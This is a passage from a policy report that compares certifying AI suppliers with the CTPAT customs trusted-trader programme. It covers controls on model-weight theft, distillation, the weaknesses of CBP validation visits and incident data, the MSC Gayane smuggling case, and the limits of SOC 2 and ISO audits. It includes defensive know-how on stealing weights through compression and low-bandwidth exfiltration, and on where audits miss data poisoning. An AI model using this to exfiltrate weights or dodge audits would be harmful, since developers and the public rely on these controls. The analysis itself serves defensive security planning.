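RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic and says that developers could build SL5 facilities now with proven technology. This is partly because RAND's design only runs finished models, with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, while the Task Force also wants to protect training and research. RAND recommends its design for national security, emergency services and pilot projects, and accepts that these constraints limit general use.

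The cost of security is a problem for any voluntary certificate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that each extra layer of protection costs a company more, while much of the benefit goes to society. A customs scheme can offer traders faster border crossings in return for putting up fences. Less paperwork seems unlikely to persuade a company to build an isolated data centre with armed guards, so protection at this level seems more likely to come from government money or compulsion.

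### Limiting who can touch the weights

A custodian can reduce the danger from insiders by giving fewer people access. At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts its output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Some of the experts wanted a total in the low tens. Others thought a limit that low was unnecessary or unworkable, since researchers need to experiment on models.

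Better interfaces ease this conflict. Most staff only need the model's answers or the results of an experiment, and software can supply those without showing them the file. RAND wants several people to approve each of the few actions that remain dangerous, such as making a full copy. Anthropic says it already requires two people to authorise access to weights.

An auditor can check most of this by comparing the list of authorised people with the system's actual permissions, then trying to make a copy with only one approval. These tests are much more direct than reading an access policy, but they can't show that two authorised people won't conspire.

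### Limiting how much data can leave

The size of the weights gives their custodian an unusual advantage against thieves. Nobody can memorise a terabyte, and sending one out over a low-bandwidth connection takes a long time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than that, whatever method they used.

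The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, take up about 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If the data centre can send out only 1 gigabyte a day, a thief would need about 1,000 days to take a full copy, even if they used the entire allowance and the custodian never noticed.

That figure understates the risk, because a version of the model that keeps only 4 bits per parameter is a quarter of the size and can still work fairly well. RAND also advises custodians to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its full size. For SL4, it suggests a much tighter limit of about 5 percent of the weights' size per year across all connections.

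| What the thief needs | Size | Time at 1 gigabyte a day | Time at 5 percent of the full size a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model at 16 bits | 1 terabyte | 1,000 days | 20 years |
| Version at 4 bits | 250 gigabytes | 250 days | 5 years |
| A tenth of the full size | 100 gigabytes | 100 days | 2 years |

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that stronger compression could shorten a theft from months to days. A certificate would therefore have to state the limit on outgoing data, the size of the model and the compression that the custodian assumed, because "outgoing data limited" would be nearly useless on its own. The certifier would have to revisit all three as techniques improve.

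The limit also has to apply to the whole site. If each of 50 researchers may take out 1 gigabyte a month, together they can take out 50 gigabytes a month, which is enough to remove the 4-bit version in five months. Encrypted drives and other physical media need their own controls, because a network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. The objection is strongest for hosts that serve the public. A gigabyte holds roughly 170 million English words, and a large inference provider may need to send more than that in a day, even without images or video. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their own limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must be sent out.

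Some measures can ease the conflict. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the answers, because ordinary text compresses more easily than weights do. It also describes having a weaker model write the full reply and ask the protected model only a few short questions. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that every message leaving a server match an incoming request, which would stop a compromised server from sending out data unprompted.

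An auditor can test a limit on outgoing data far more convincingly than a dataset. At SL4, RAND asks custodians to place software inside the protected area that constantly tries to reach the outside, and to have a team try to smuggle data out by hand. If the limit is built into the hardware, a certifier could watch such an attempt fail. Anthropic had already introduced preliminary limits on outgoing data by May 2025, though SL4 requires hardware limits on every connection.

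### Encrypting the weights while they run

Ordinary encryption protects a stored file, but a chip normally has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. *Confidential computing* keeps this step inside a protected part of the hardware that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. A developer can check it before releasing the decryption key, so the weights can be decrypted only on a machine running approved software.

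This suits a custodian certificate well because the developer can repeat the check each time it sends out the weights, whereas an auditor's visit covers only one moment. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing was an important next step, although it was not yet ready for routine use. RAND wanted the key to exist only inside the protected hardware, and the approved software to be able to output only the model's response.

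According to Thiergart and colleagues, the protection offered by AI chips on sale in early 2026 varied, and some chips relied on the host computer's main processor for part of it. Manufacturers generally did not promise to stop physical attacks, which is a problem when the custodian has the chips in its own building. *CloakLM* adds that encrypting data as it moves between components does not protect weights in a chip's memory from someone who can read that memory.

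An attestation also proves only which program is running. If the approved program has a flaw, or permits several harmless operations that together reveal the weights, the attestation will still be valid. Somebody has to review the program, and a certificate should list the reviewer and the version reviewed.

### Standards and duties for custodians

Certifiers need agreed requirements, which were still being developed in 2026. When IAPS wrote its report, no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study of what existing standards leave out, argues that these sites need separate treatment because they hold so much value in one place and are targets for both states and insiders.

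In July 2026, NIST released a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), that covers threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, links the draft to the US administration's plan for new standards for high-security AI data centres. The agenda for NIST's workshop that month (NIST, 2026) also lists a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework for a data-centre standard. In Europe, the standards body ETSI has issued requirements for AI computing platforms. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, they prohibit remote access to the most powerful accounts and call for checks that nobody has altered the system's software.

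American defence contractors that hold models may face a binding duty under the security framework that Congress ordered for the Pentagon's AI suppliers. For other custodians, much of the pressure comes through developers' own policies. *AI companies aren't planning to secure* says that Google DeepMind's framework recommends security from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do, but lacks the details that would make the plans credible. A developer that follows such a policy would need its hosts to meet the same level. RAND likewise says that, from SL3 upward, any supplier that could reach sensitive material should have security to match the developer's. A certificate could record that match if it named the level.

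### Copying a model without taking its weights

A competitor can also copy much of what a model does by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and it doesn't require access to the weights. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling models including Claude, GPT and Gemini on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

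Limits on outgoing data offer little protection, because the data centre has to send out the model's answers. An inference provider can look for suspicious patterns of questions and limit how many each account may ask, and RAND includes such measures from SL3 upwards. A host that only stores the weights doesn't see the questions, so a certificate could cover this monitoring as a separate activity for firms that serve the model.

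Unauthorised use is a separate problem, because people can misuse a model without copying anything. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given to a contractor.

A custody certificate also would not protect the research methods behind a model. These sit in code, documents and people's heads, and someone can pass on a valuable one in a short conversation, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out. Even tight limits on outgoing data would not stop this kind of leak.

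## How thoroughly do customs authorities check trusted traders?

An AI supplier's certificate would mean little unless somebody had checked the supplier carefully. GAO's repeated reviews of CTPAT since its early years show how such checking works in practice. In 2005 CBP had visited only about a tenth of the companies it had certified. Its visits are now far more regular, but they are short, arranged in advance, and roughly four years apart for a typical member.

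### What happens on a validation visit

In 2008, GAO described how a visit works. The CBP specialist responsible for a company first researches its import history, transport routes and facilities. The specialist then picks possible sites and discusses them with the company, and CTPAT's director approves the final choice. The company gets 30 days' notice, an agenda and a list of documents to have ready. For importers, the specialist should also visit foreign sites, although China refused to let CBP's staff in.

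The on-site part takes 4 to 12 hours. The company explains how it assesses risks and what it does about them. The specialist asks questions, reads policies and other evidence, and tours the facility. CBP then sends the company a report, which may recommend or require improvements. In 2008, specialists wrote these reports mainly from their own notes and memory.

The specialist doesn't test whether the security measures work. For example, the specialist may read a company's procedure for container seals but doesn't try to get a container with a broken seal past its gate. CBP considered such tests impractical because membership is voluntary, CBP's resources are limited and it has no jurisdiction over foreign firms. GAO accepted this but suggested that specialists ask for the results of the security audits that some members conduct on themselves. CBP didn't require specialists to use these audits,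 and none of the 11 GAO interviewed were using them.

Advance notice matters more for measures that a company can change quickly. In 30 days, it can update its visitor log and remind the guards to check badges, but it can't easily move its warehouse. Agreeing the sites with the company is another weakness, since the company may steer the specialist towards its best ones. Even without steering, the sites could be unrepresentative. GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005) describes the validation of a large retailer that imported the vast majority of its goods from Asia, but the validation team reviewed facilities in Central America.

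In 2006, CBP gave its specialists an electronic questionnaire so that they would all collect the same information. The shortest version had about 250 lines and the longest more than 900. Specialists could skip questions that seemed irrelevant, but the software recorded "no" for every unanswered question. A "no" could therefore mean that the company lacked the measure, that the question didn't apply, or that the specialist had never reached it. As a result, GAO could not analyse the 329 questionnaires in its sample. CBP could not reliably analyse them either, so it had no good way to learn which weaknesses were common among its members.

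CBP also did little to make sure that companies fixed the problems it found. GAO read three validation reports and their cover letters, which a senior CBP official had supplied as typical. In two of the letters, CBP told companies that they qualified for Tier 2 or Tier 3 but listed changes they still had to make to meet the minimum criteria. One company, for example, still needed a system for detecting abuse of its computers. CBP encouraged specialists to follow up but didn't require it, and the next validation didn't have to include the site where the problem had been.

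Nearly every company passed. By the end of 2007 CBP had validated 6,290 companies and suspended or removed 146 of them, about 2 percent. Perhaps most companies did have good security, since they had volunteered and had a month to prepare. But a visit that was too easy to pass would produce the same figure, and without any testing it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

### Benefits before verification

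When CTPAT began in 2001, CBP gave companies benefits as soon as it received their applications. In February 2004, it started reviewing each company's description of its own security and checking importers' records of customs violations before granting benefits. These checks could reveal a bad history or an incomplete application, but not whether the company was doing what it had described, which CBP left to the validation visit.

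By November 2004, according to GAO, CBP had certified about 4,200 members and had validated 409 of them, or about 10 percent, with a visit. The other 90 percent could receive lighter inspections based largely on their own accounts of their security.

CBP originally planned to validate every member within three years of certification. But membership grew from about 1,700 companies in January 2003 to 7,312 in November 2004, and CBP had only 40 specialists in the summer of 2004. CBP dropped the target and didn't set a new one.

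CBP also had no guideline on the minimum a specialist had to examine for a visit to count as a validation, and it discouraged staff from using a fixed checklist because it didn't want to appear to be conducting an audit. The specialist and the company agreed which measures to look at, and the visit covered only a few of them. Two validated companies might therefore have had very different checks, and an outsider could not have told from their status which one CBP had examined more closely.

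The tier system partly fixed this problem by holding back the larger benefits until after a visit. In 2008, however, CBP applied the tiers only to importers. Carriers, brokers and other members, about 52 percent of the total, received all their benefits as soon as CBP certified them. GAO reports that CBP had considered tiers for these companies but could not think of anything extra to give them. A certifier of AI suppliers could easily have the same problem if the certificate itself is the main reward, because the certifier would have little left to withhold until the visit.

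### How many members CBP visits

After the 2005 report, CBP increased its number of specialists from 41 that year to 156 by September 2007. It expected each to complete about 20 validations a year. By the end of 2007 it had validated 79 percent of the companies it had certified.

CBP then had trouble tracking which visits were due. In August 2015 it moved its records to a new data system, Portal 2.0. GAO found in 2017 that the system sometimes changed a company's certification date when managers transferred the company from one specialist to another. Managers also struggled to retrieve older records, so their first work plan for 2016 had the wrong number of companies due for validation. To correct the dates, each specialist had to go through the files of all their companies, about 80 to 100, by hand.

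The system also caused problems after the visits. Some specialists had to write their reports offline and paste them in section by section. Companies normally had 90 days to say how they would fix any failings, but CBP had to give some of them longer because they could not open their reports. Some repairs to the system created new faults, including one that archived reports before supervisors could review them.

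These problems seem to have wasted a lot of time without causing CBP to miss many visits. GAO confirmed that CBP's field offices were tracking completed validations in their own records, but each office did this differently, so headquarters had no consistent count.

CBP carried out more than 2,400 validations in 2024, according to the *CTPAT 2024 Impact Report*, a summary of CBP's figures by the consultancy CT Strategies. The program has almost 11,000 members, so at that rate CBP would visit each one about every four and a half years. If CBP had already validated every member, it would need to make about 2,750 visits a year to meet the four-year legal limit. CBP therefore appears to be working close to the legal minimum, though one year's total can't show how many visits were overdue.

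Some of the visits may also be remote. According to GAO, CBP's work plan for fiscal year 2025 covers both in-person and virtual visits. A video call can show a specialist documents and perhaps a fence, but the company chooses what to film.

### Staff, money and security criteria

The number of companies per employee has changed a lot since the scheme began. The table combines figures from GAO's four reports. The staff numbers for the first three dates count security specialists, but the 2025 number counts everyone who works on CTPAT, so the 2025 ratio makes CBP look slightly better staffed than it is.

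| Date | Members | Staff | Members per employee | Annual budget | Budget per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2004 | 7,312 | 40 | 183 | $18 million | $2,500 |
| Late 2007 | 7,948 | 156 | 51 | $55 million | $6,900 |
| September 2016 | 11,490 | 146 | 79 | $36 million | $3,100 |
| Mid-2025 | Almost 11,000 | 157 | 70 | $40.5 million | $3,700 |

CTPAT was best resourced around 2007, soon after GAO first criticized it and Congress wrote it into law. It now has about half as much money per member, before adjusting for inflation. Its budget stayed at $40.5 million every year from 2020 to 2025, so it bought less each year as prices rose.

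The $3,700 has to pay for everything CTPAT does for a member, including application review, the yearly update of its security profile, and advice. Even if CBP had spent its whole CTPAT budget on the 2,400 validations of 2024, it would have had only about $17,000 for each, to cover preparation, travel (often abroad), the visit and the report.

The law requires CBP to write a plan each year that matches CTPAT's staff to its expected workload. CBP had no such plan, and officials told GAO that they had not known about the requirement. They did have a yearly plan that set how many validations each specialist should do. But specialists also have to investigate when a member is involved in smuggling or another security incident, and nobody had estimated how much time this would take.

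CBP must also review its security criteria every year and update them where necessary. Officials said that an update in 2020 was the first since the scheme began in 2001, but GAO's 2008 report says that CBP replaced its early, loosely worded guidelines with firmer criteria for most types of business between 2005 and 2007. On either account, most members worked to the same criteria for at least 12 years before the 2020 update. Officials said they had reviewed some of the criteria again since then but could not produce any record of it.

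Computer security advice from 2007 would have been badly out of date by 2019, although a fence that kept intruders out in 2007 probably still did. Criteria for AI suppliers would go out of date even faster. A specialist who carries out a visit perfectly can still miss a new kind of attack if the criteria don't mention it.

### The case for light checks

In its reply to the 2005 report, CBP said that CTPAT was a voluntary partnership, not a programme for confirming that importers obeyed regulations, and that GAO had put too much weight on validation. It described CTPAT as one of several layers of security and said the programme let it concentrate inspections on other companies.

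This is a reasonable argument for checking members less often than a regulator would. GAO answered that the layers are not independent, because membership makes an inspection less likely. If CBP wrongly trusts a company, a border inspection is also less likely to catch the mistake. GAO seems right, and its point would apply even more strongly to AI suppliers if developers stopped testing data or models because the supplier had a certificate.

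CBP also said that it decided which members to visit first based on import volumes, past violations and the threat in particular regions. A company involved in a seizure was supposed to go to the top of the list. Later, CBP revalidated long-haul trucking companies in Mexico every year because of the risk of drug smuggling. This is a sensible use of scarce staff, since spreading visits equally would waste some on companies that pose little danger.

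But CBP used risk only to decide the order of its visits, and the number it made depended on how many staff it had. Officials told GAO in 2005 that they were doing as many validations as their resources allowed, and they had not worked out how many the scheme needed. Risk-based sampling would justify a low rate of visits much better if CBP had first decided how much assurance it wanted and calculated the rate from that.

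CBP has usually responded to criticism. After the 2017 report it gave all its field offices a common worksheet for tracking validations, and headquarters began to receive monthly counts. In March 2019 it finished correcting faulty data on whether members were getting fewer inspections. GAO has closed both of its 2017 recommendations as implemented.

These corrections improved CBP's records of its visits but did not make the visits more thorough. They also left CBP without a measure of whether CTPAT made supply chains more secure, a larger gap that GAO had described in 2008. At that time CBP tracked 16 indicators, such as how quickly it processed applications, how satisfied members were and how many foreign governments had signed agreements with it. CBP replied that deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can count the smugglers who gave up. GAO agreed, but suggested that CBP could at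 least count the weaknesses its specialists found and companies then fixed. In 2026 GAO was still asking for goals based on results.

### The same staffing for AI suppliers

With the same staff and budget per member as CTPAT, a scheme with 700 AI suppliers would have about 10 employees and a budget of $2.6 million a year. Each employee would look after about 70 suppliers and, working 2,000 hours a year, would have less than 29 hours a year for each one, including travel and paperwork.

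This is far too little time to search a vendor's dataset for poisoned records by hand. In the earlier example of 250 poisoned records among 10 million, an employee who spent all 29 hours reading would get through about 1,700 records and have a 4 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one. Checking the vendor's procedures would be a better use of the time.

Checks on a fine-tuning vendor can rely more on software, but a person has to investigate the alarms. If each of an employee's 70 suppliers delivered 50 models a year, a detector that wrongly flagged 2 percent of clean models, roughly the rate in Bulut's experiment, would produce about 70 false alarms a year for that employee. Investigating them at three working days each would take most of the employee's time.

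A specialist could test the access controls at one of a weight custodian's sites in a day. But if the custodian had six data centres and inspectors covered one per visit at CTPAT's pace, they would need more than 25 years to cover them all.

The interval between visits may be a bigger problem than their length. Under a four-year cycle, a supplier that passed in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, would be due for its second visit in December 2026. By then it would probably have replaced most of its hardware, software and products. The supplier could also change a security setting minutes after the specialist left, whereas a trader would need much longer to remove a fence.

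An AI scheme could have more staff per member, however. CTPAT spreads its staff thinly because it has almost 11,000 members, and far fewer companies store the weights of leading AI models. A scheme with 100 of these companies could give each one a full-time examiner and still employ fewer people than CTPAT does. At CTPAT's average cost of about $258,000 per employee, the examiners would cost roughly $26 million a year, although people with the skills to test the companies' systems would probably cost more.

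## Are certified traders involved in fewer security incidents?

CTPAT members are involved in only a small share of the security incidents that CBP records, but the records can't show whether membership makes a company safer. In its 2026 review, GAO counted about 215,000 incidents in the cargo supply chain in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. About 2,200 of them, or 1 percent, involved CTPAT members. About 4 percent of all members, or 480, had at least one incident.

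Members may be lower-risk and doing a good job, but the 1 percent is poor evidence of either. The consultancy CT Strategies nevertheless thought it supported CBP's treatment of members as lower-risk, and a commentary on the legal website Mondaq concluded from it that members were "generally doing a great job".

### Why the 1 percent is misleading

Members account for over half of US imports by value. If they were involved in only 1 percent of incidents, non-members had about 100 times as many incidents per dollar of imports, a gap large enough to cast doubt on the comparison.

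Much of this gap comes from parcels. About 174,000 of the incidents, or 81 percent, involved express consignments, which couriers deliver door to door. A smuggler can send hundreds of small packages, and each one that CBP seizes can count as an incident, although together they may be worth less than one container of televisions. Without express consignments, about 41,000 recorded incidents remain. If all 2,200 incidents involving members were among these, the members' share would be about 5 percent. Their share could be lower, because some of the 2,200 may have involved parcels. At 5 percent, non-members would have roughly 18 times as many incidents per dollar as members, rather than 100 times as many.

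The two counts also cover different kinds of incident. Counterfeit goods were the largest category in CBP's seizure records and featured in 39 percent of incidents across the whole supply chain. CTPAT's own log of incidents involving members contained only two cases under intellectual property, the category for counterfeits, over the first four years, but 374 in fiscal year 2024. Officials told GAO that around then the programme had started to log seizures with small trademark violations, along with chemicals used to make fentanyl.

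This change helps explain why incidents involving members appeared to rise fourfold in one year, from 245 to 1,043. Intellectual property and a miscellaneous category, which includes ammunition and unsafe consumer products, made up about nine-tenths of the increase. Drug incidents fell by half, from 200 to 99, so members' record looks much worse or much better depending on which figure is used.

| Period and incidents counted | Involving members | All incidents | Members' share |
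|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2024, everything | 2,200 | 215,000 | 1% |
| 2020–2024, without express consignments | At most 2,200 | 41,000 | At most 5% |
| 2024 only, without express consignments | At most 1,043 | 12,000 | At most 9% |

### What the log leaves out

Headquarters staff compile the log by checking CBP's seizure database each day and copying out the cases that involve members. They leave out incidents that members report themselves and those that CTPAT's field offices discover. The programme's acting director believed that members seldom reported incidents, but nobody could give GAO a number. CT Strategies, which advises companies in the programme, says that in many cases members find potential violations themselves. If so, the log could be missing many incidents.

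Other errors push the count up. Staff make a separate entry for each member linked to an incident, so one seizure can look like several. GAO found four entries with the same date, place, drug and quantity, each naming a different company. GAO tried to account for such problems and considered the data good enough for approximate totals.

The log and the seizure database don't match well, either. For fiscal year 2020, the log lists 62 incidents involving rail carriers that belong to CTPAT, while the database lists only 52 incidents on trains nationwide. One likely reason is that the database omits cases in which CBP seized nothing, such as when it found people hiding on a train. So dividing one count by the other gives only a rough idea of the members' share of incidents.

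### Which members had incidents

The 4 percent figure averages over very different businesses. The table combines GAO's incident counts with its breakdown of the membership in August 2025, so the shares are approximate.

| Type of member | Members | Members with an incident | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and sea carriers | Fewer than 110 | 65 | More than half |
| US/Canada highway carriers | 2,000 | 71 | 4% |
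| Importers | 3,300 | 49 | 1.5% |
| Foreign manufacturers | 2,000 | 22 | 1% |

An airline carries goods for thousands of customers, any of whom may be smuggling, while an importer mostly handles its own goods. The gap in incidents therefore probably doesn't mean that air and sea carriers are dozens of times more careless than importers. A fair comparison would have to divide incidents by the amount of cargo each company handled, which GAO's figures don't allow.

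The incidents were also concentrated in a third of the companies. Two-thirds of the 480 members had one incident each over the five years, while the other 160 averaged roughly 14.

An AI scheme would have the same difficulty. A cloud host that stores weights for 50 developers has more opportunities for a breach than a firm that labels data for one. If a certifier published only the number of breaches at each supplier, the largest suppliers would look the most dangerous, regardless of their security.

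### Inspection and selection

Even a comparison per container could favour members unfairly, because CBP inspects their cargo less. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 containers holds drugs, whether or not the importer is a member, and that CBP opens 5 percent of non-members' containers but only 1 percent of members'. If it picks them at random, it will find five times as many drug shipments per container imported among non-members. The certificate would seem to work although it had made no difference. Likewise, if developers tested data from certified vendors less often, they would find less of the poisoned data from those vendors.

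Selection is another possible explanation. Careful companies are more likely to volunteer, CBP checks applicants' records before it admits them, and it sometimes expels members after an incident. This would make CTPAT members safer than average even if joining had not led any company to improve its security.

I think selection matters less to a developer choosing a supplier than to a government deciding whether to make certification compulsory. The developer wants to know whether a certified vendor is safer than an uncertified one, and doesn't much care whether it was already safe when it applied. Selection matters to the government because a scheme that only identifies careful companies won't make careless ones safer. Lighter inspection of certified vendors is a problem for both, since it can make those vendors appear safer when they aren't.

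GAO's report gives no incident rate for non-members, so it can't show whether members are involved in fewer incidents. A year earlier, GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025) called on CBP's parent department to do more to assess whether its approach to maritime cargo was effective. Comparing companies before and after they join would not be enough, because CBP inspects companies less once they join and would find fewer incidents even if nothing else had changed.

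CBP could get a much better answer by opening members' and non-members' containers at random and at the same rate. If 1 in 1,000 of non-members' containers held contraband and 1 in 2,000 of members' did, CBP would need to open about 47,000 from each group to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. The total, about 94,000, is less than 1 percent of the 11 million containers that arrive by sea each year, a CBP figure reported in FreightWaves' *MSC loses preferred customs status over cocaine bust on ship (with video)*. Detecting a difference in something as rare as a smuggled weapon would require opening far more.

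### What CBP does after an incident

Under CBP's guidance, staff should carry out a "post-incident analysis" every time an incident involves a member, to work out who was at fault and whether CBP should suspend or remove the company. Staff did 35 of these analyses for the roughly 2,200 incidents in the period GAO reviewed. Officials said staff carried out an analysis only when the programme's leaders told them to, and that they first asked the member for more information. The officials called the guidance outdated and began discussing a new version in April 2025.

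According to GAO, CBP suspended or removed 166 of the 480 members, or 35 percent, but this count is uncertain. Of the 166 records, 99 lacked at least one piece of information, and GAO found 30 instances in which CBP seemed to have recorded the same suspension more than once. If each of these added one extra record, the true number would be closer to 136, or 28 percent. But GAO also found seven cases in which a record was missing. It concluded that the enforcement data were not reliable enough for the analysis it had planned.

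GAO also picked five of the members at random and read their files. In eight incidents, staff had noted, without further explanation, that they would not investigate. One of these was a seizure of prescription medicine in September 2021 involving an air carrier. The carrier kept its membership and was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023, and in three more during the suspension. CBP reinstated it in April 2024. By the end of September 2024, it had been involved in 76 more, including one on the day it was reinstated, and GAO found no sign that CBP had taken further action.

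Some of the jump after April 2024 probably reflects the wider recording that began around then. GAO also doesn't say how much cargo the carrier handled, so it may have been a huge airline with an ordinary rate of incidents. If so, CBP should still have been able to explain why it suspended the carrier in 2023 and what had changed by April 2024.

CBP responds that its staff try to correct a member's weaknesses before suspending the member, and that they judge each case on its circumstances. There is a good argument for this approach, since a company that leaves the scheme no longer has to listen to CBP's advice. A company that expects to lose its status over any incident also has a strong reason to hide incidents. CT Strategies tells members that prompt reporting will count in their favour.

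However, CBP can correct a weakness only if it knows what it was, and it would rarely have learned this from 35 analyses. Officials had not planned for this work partly because they didn't expect members to be involved in incidents. The department accepted all of GAO's recommendations, which include setting written criteria for when to investigate and when to suspend.

### The MSC Gayane

One of the largest drug seizures in US history involved a CTPAT member, the Mediterranean Shipping Company (MSC). On June 17, 2019, a few months before the period GAO examined, agents boarded the MSC Gayane, a container ship operated by the company, when it arrived in Philadelphia and found almost 20 tons of cocaine, worth over $1 billion. In a log like CTPAT's, this would count as one incident, the same as a small seizure of counterfeit goods.

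Miller reports in *How shipping giant MSC reacted to billion-dollar cocaine bust* that, according to prosecutors, at least eight of the crew of just over 20 took part in the smuggling. Four had taken jobs on the ship to smuggle, and they recruited the others. Speedboats met the ship at night off South America, and the crew used its crane to lift the cocaine aboard. They hid it in containers of legitimate cargo and closed them again with counterfeit seals.

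MSC told a US court that its procedures against smuggling had been robust for years. The procedures and the smuggling could both have been real, because insiders with fake seals can get round a well-written seal policy. A CTPAT specialist who read the policy would have had little chance of noticing the smuggling.

There had been warnings, however. *Montenegrin National Charged with Maritime Narcotrafficking of Over 20 Tons of Cocaine* (2022), a press release from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, lists two earlier seizures from the same alleged conspiracy. Officers found about 1,400 kilograms of cocaine on the MSC Carlotta in February 2019 and more than 500 kilograms on the MSC Desiree in March. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that CBP suspended MSC's certification only after the Gayane seizure.

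MSC confirmed the suspension in a notice to customers and said it was not the target of the investigation. The suspension was for 90 days, according to *MSC C-TPAT Certification Suspended for 90 Days by United States CBP* (2019), a notice from the customs broker Shapiro. *MSC Suffers Cocaine Hangover as Handling Falls, Status Reinstated*, from the trade-data firm Panjiva, later reported that MSC had regained its status.

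It is hard to tell how much the suspension itself hurt MSC. The company told customers that its certificate was "temporarily suspended – not revoked" and that they should expect minimal disruption, perhaps with extra inspections of some containers from Central and South America. But according to Panjiva, MSC's shipments to the United States in August 2019 were 5.6 percent lower than a year earlier, and those from Central and South America were 38.6 percent lower. The suspension may not explain the whole drop, because some customers may have left over the publicity and MSC was also short of a ship.

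Other penalties were much heavier. CBP seized the Gayane itself on July 4, under a warrant obtained by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. To get the ship back, MSC had to deposit $10 million and provide a bond for another $40 million. In December 2022, Bloomberg reported that the government was seeking $700 million or more in penalties, according to FreightWaves' *Shipping giant MSC faces more fallout from cocaine cases*. MSC rejected Bloomberg's description of the company as "infiltrated" by a cartel and said the case concerned a small number of seafarers, according to Schuler's *MSC Says Bloomberg Article on MSC Gayane Drug Bust Rehashes Old News* (2022). The criminal cases were still going on in November 2026, when Goran Gogic, a former boxer, admitted conspiring to smuggle 20 tons of cocaine through US ports on cargo ships, according to ABC News' *Ex-boxer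 Goran Gogic pleads guilty to drug charge* (2026).

MSC expected to spend more than $100 million on extra security from 2019 to 2024, including guards, remotely monitored cameras and containers that detect tampering. CBP says it prefers this kind of correction to punishment. But losing a valuable ship was surely a stronger incentive than losing a customs status for 90 days. A private certifier of AI suppliers could not seize anything, so suspending the certificate might be the heaviest penalty it could impose.

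## How reliable are the audits behind AI suppliers' certificates?

AI suppliers already have certificates to show customers, mainly SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates. An honest audit is fair evidence that a supplier follows its own security procedures. But the supplier chooses and pays the auditor, and none of these audits requires anyone to test a dataset or a model for poisoning. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that hundreds of companies had SOC 2 reports with almost no auditing behind them. Research on other industries suggests that auditors report much more honestly when someone other than the audited company pays them and repeats some of their work.

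### What SOC 2 and ISO auditors examine

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, writes the criteria for SOC 2, and licensed accountants carry out the examinations. Every examination covers security, and the supplier decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The supplier also decides which of its systems the auditor examines. A dataset vendor could include the site where customers download data but leave out the software its annotators use, and only a customer who read the report closely would notice.

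The supplier then lists its own controls, such as a rule that managers review all user accounts every quarter, and the auditor judges whether they are enough to meet the criteria. The AICPA publishes "points of focus" to help with this judgement, but according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a supplier's controls don't have to address every point.

For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed as of a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. A CTPAT specialist does less, since CBP's visits don't include tests of whether security measures work. The auditor may question staff, watch them work, inspect records or repeat a control to see if it gives the same result. Questioning is the weakest of these methods. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises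 of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, warns that a rushed auditor may take the client's word on matters that need a proper test.

Auditors usually check a sample of records. If 2 percent of a supplier's software changes skipped the required approval, an auditor who checks 25 changes at random has only a 40 percent chance of finding at least one unapproved change. Sampling can show whether staff usually follow a rule, but it is unlikely to find a single change made by an attacker.

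ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 are standards for management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews a company uses to manage risk. ISO 27001 covers risks to information security, and ISO 42001 covers risks from developing or using AI. The company again defines the scope. It assesses its own risks, decides which of the standard's suggested controls to apply, and justifies leaving out the rest. A certification body then reads the documents, visits the company and samples evidence that staff do what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year in between.

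| Audit | What the auditor examines | Main evidence | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Design of the supplier's controls | Documents and interviews | One date |
| SOC 2 Type II | Design and operation of the controls | Samples of records, plus documents and interviews | Usually 3 to 12 months |
| ISO 27001 | Management of information security | Documents, interviews and sampled records | Three-year certificate, yearly audits |
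| ISO 42001 | Management of AI risks | Documents, interviews and sampled records | Three-year certificate, yearly audits |

The inference provider Fireworks AI holds ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 certificates and a SOC 2 Type II report. It says ISO 27001 covers access, encryption, incident response and vendor management, and ISO 42001 covers risk assessment, transparency and reducing bias. A supplier could handle all of these well and still have 250 poisoned documents in its training data.

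ISO 42001 comes closest to addressing the problem, because its suggested controls include recording where data came from and checking its quality. A company could decide to scan its data for poisoning as part of these controls, and an auditor would then check that it had. But the standard doesn't require the scan, and a company that never considered poisoning could still get a certificate if its auditor accepted its risk assessment.

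### Audits that rest on other audits

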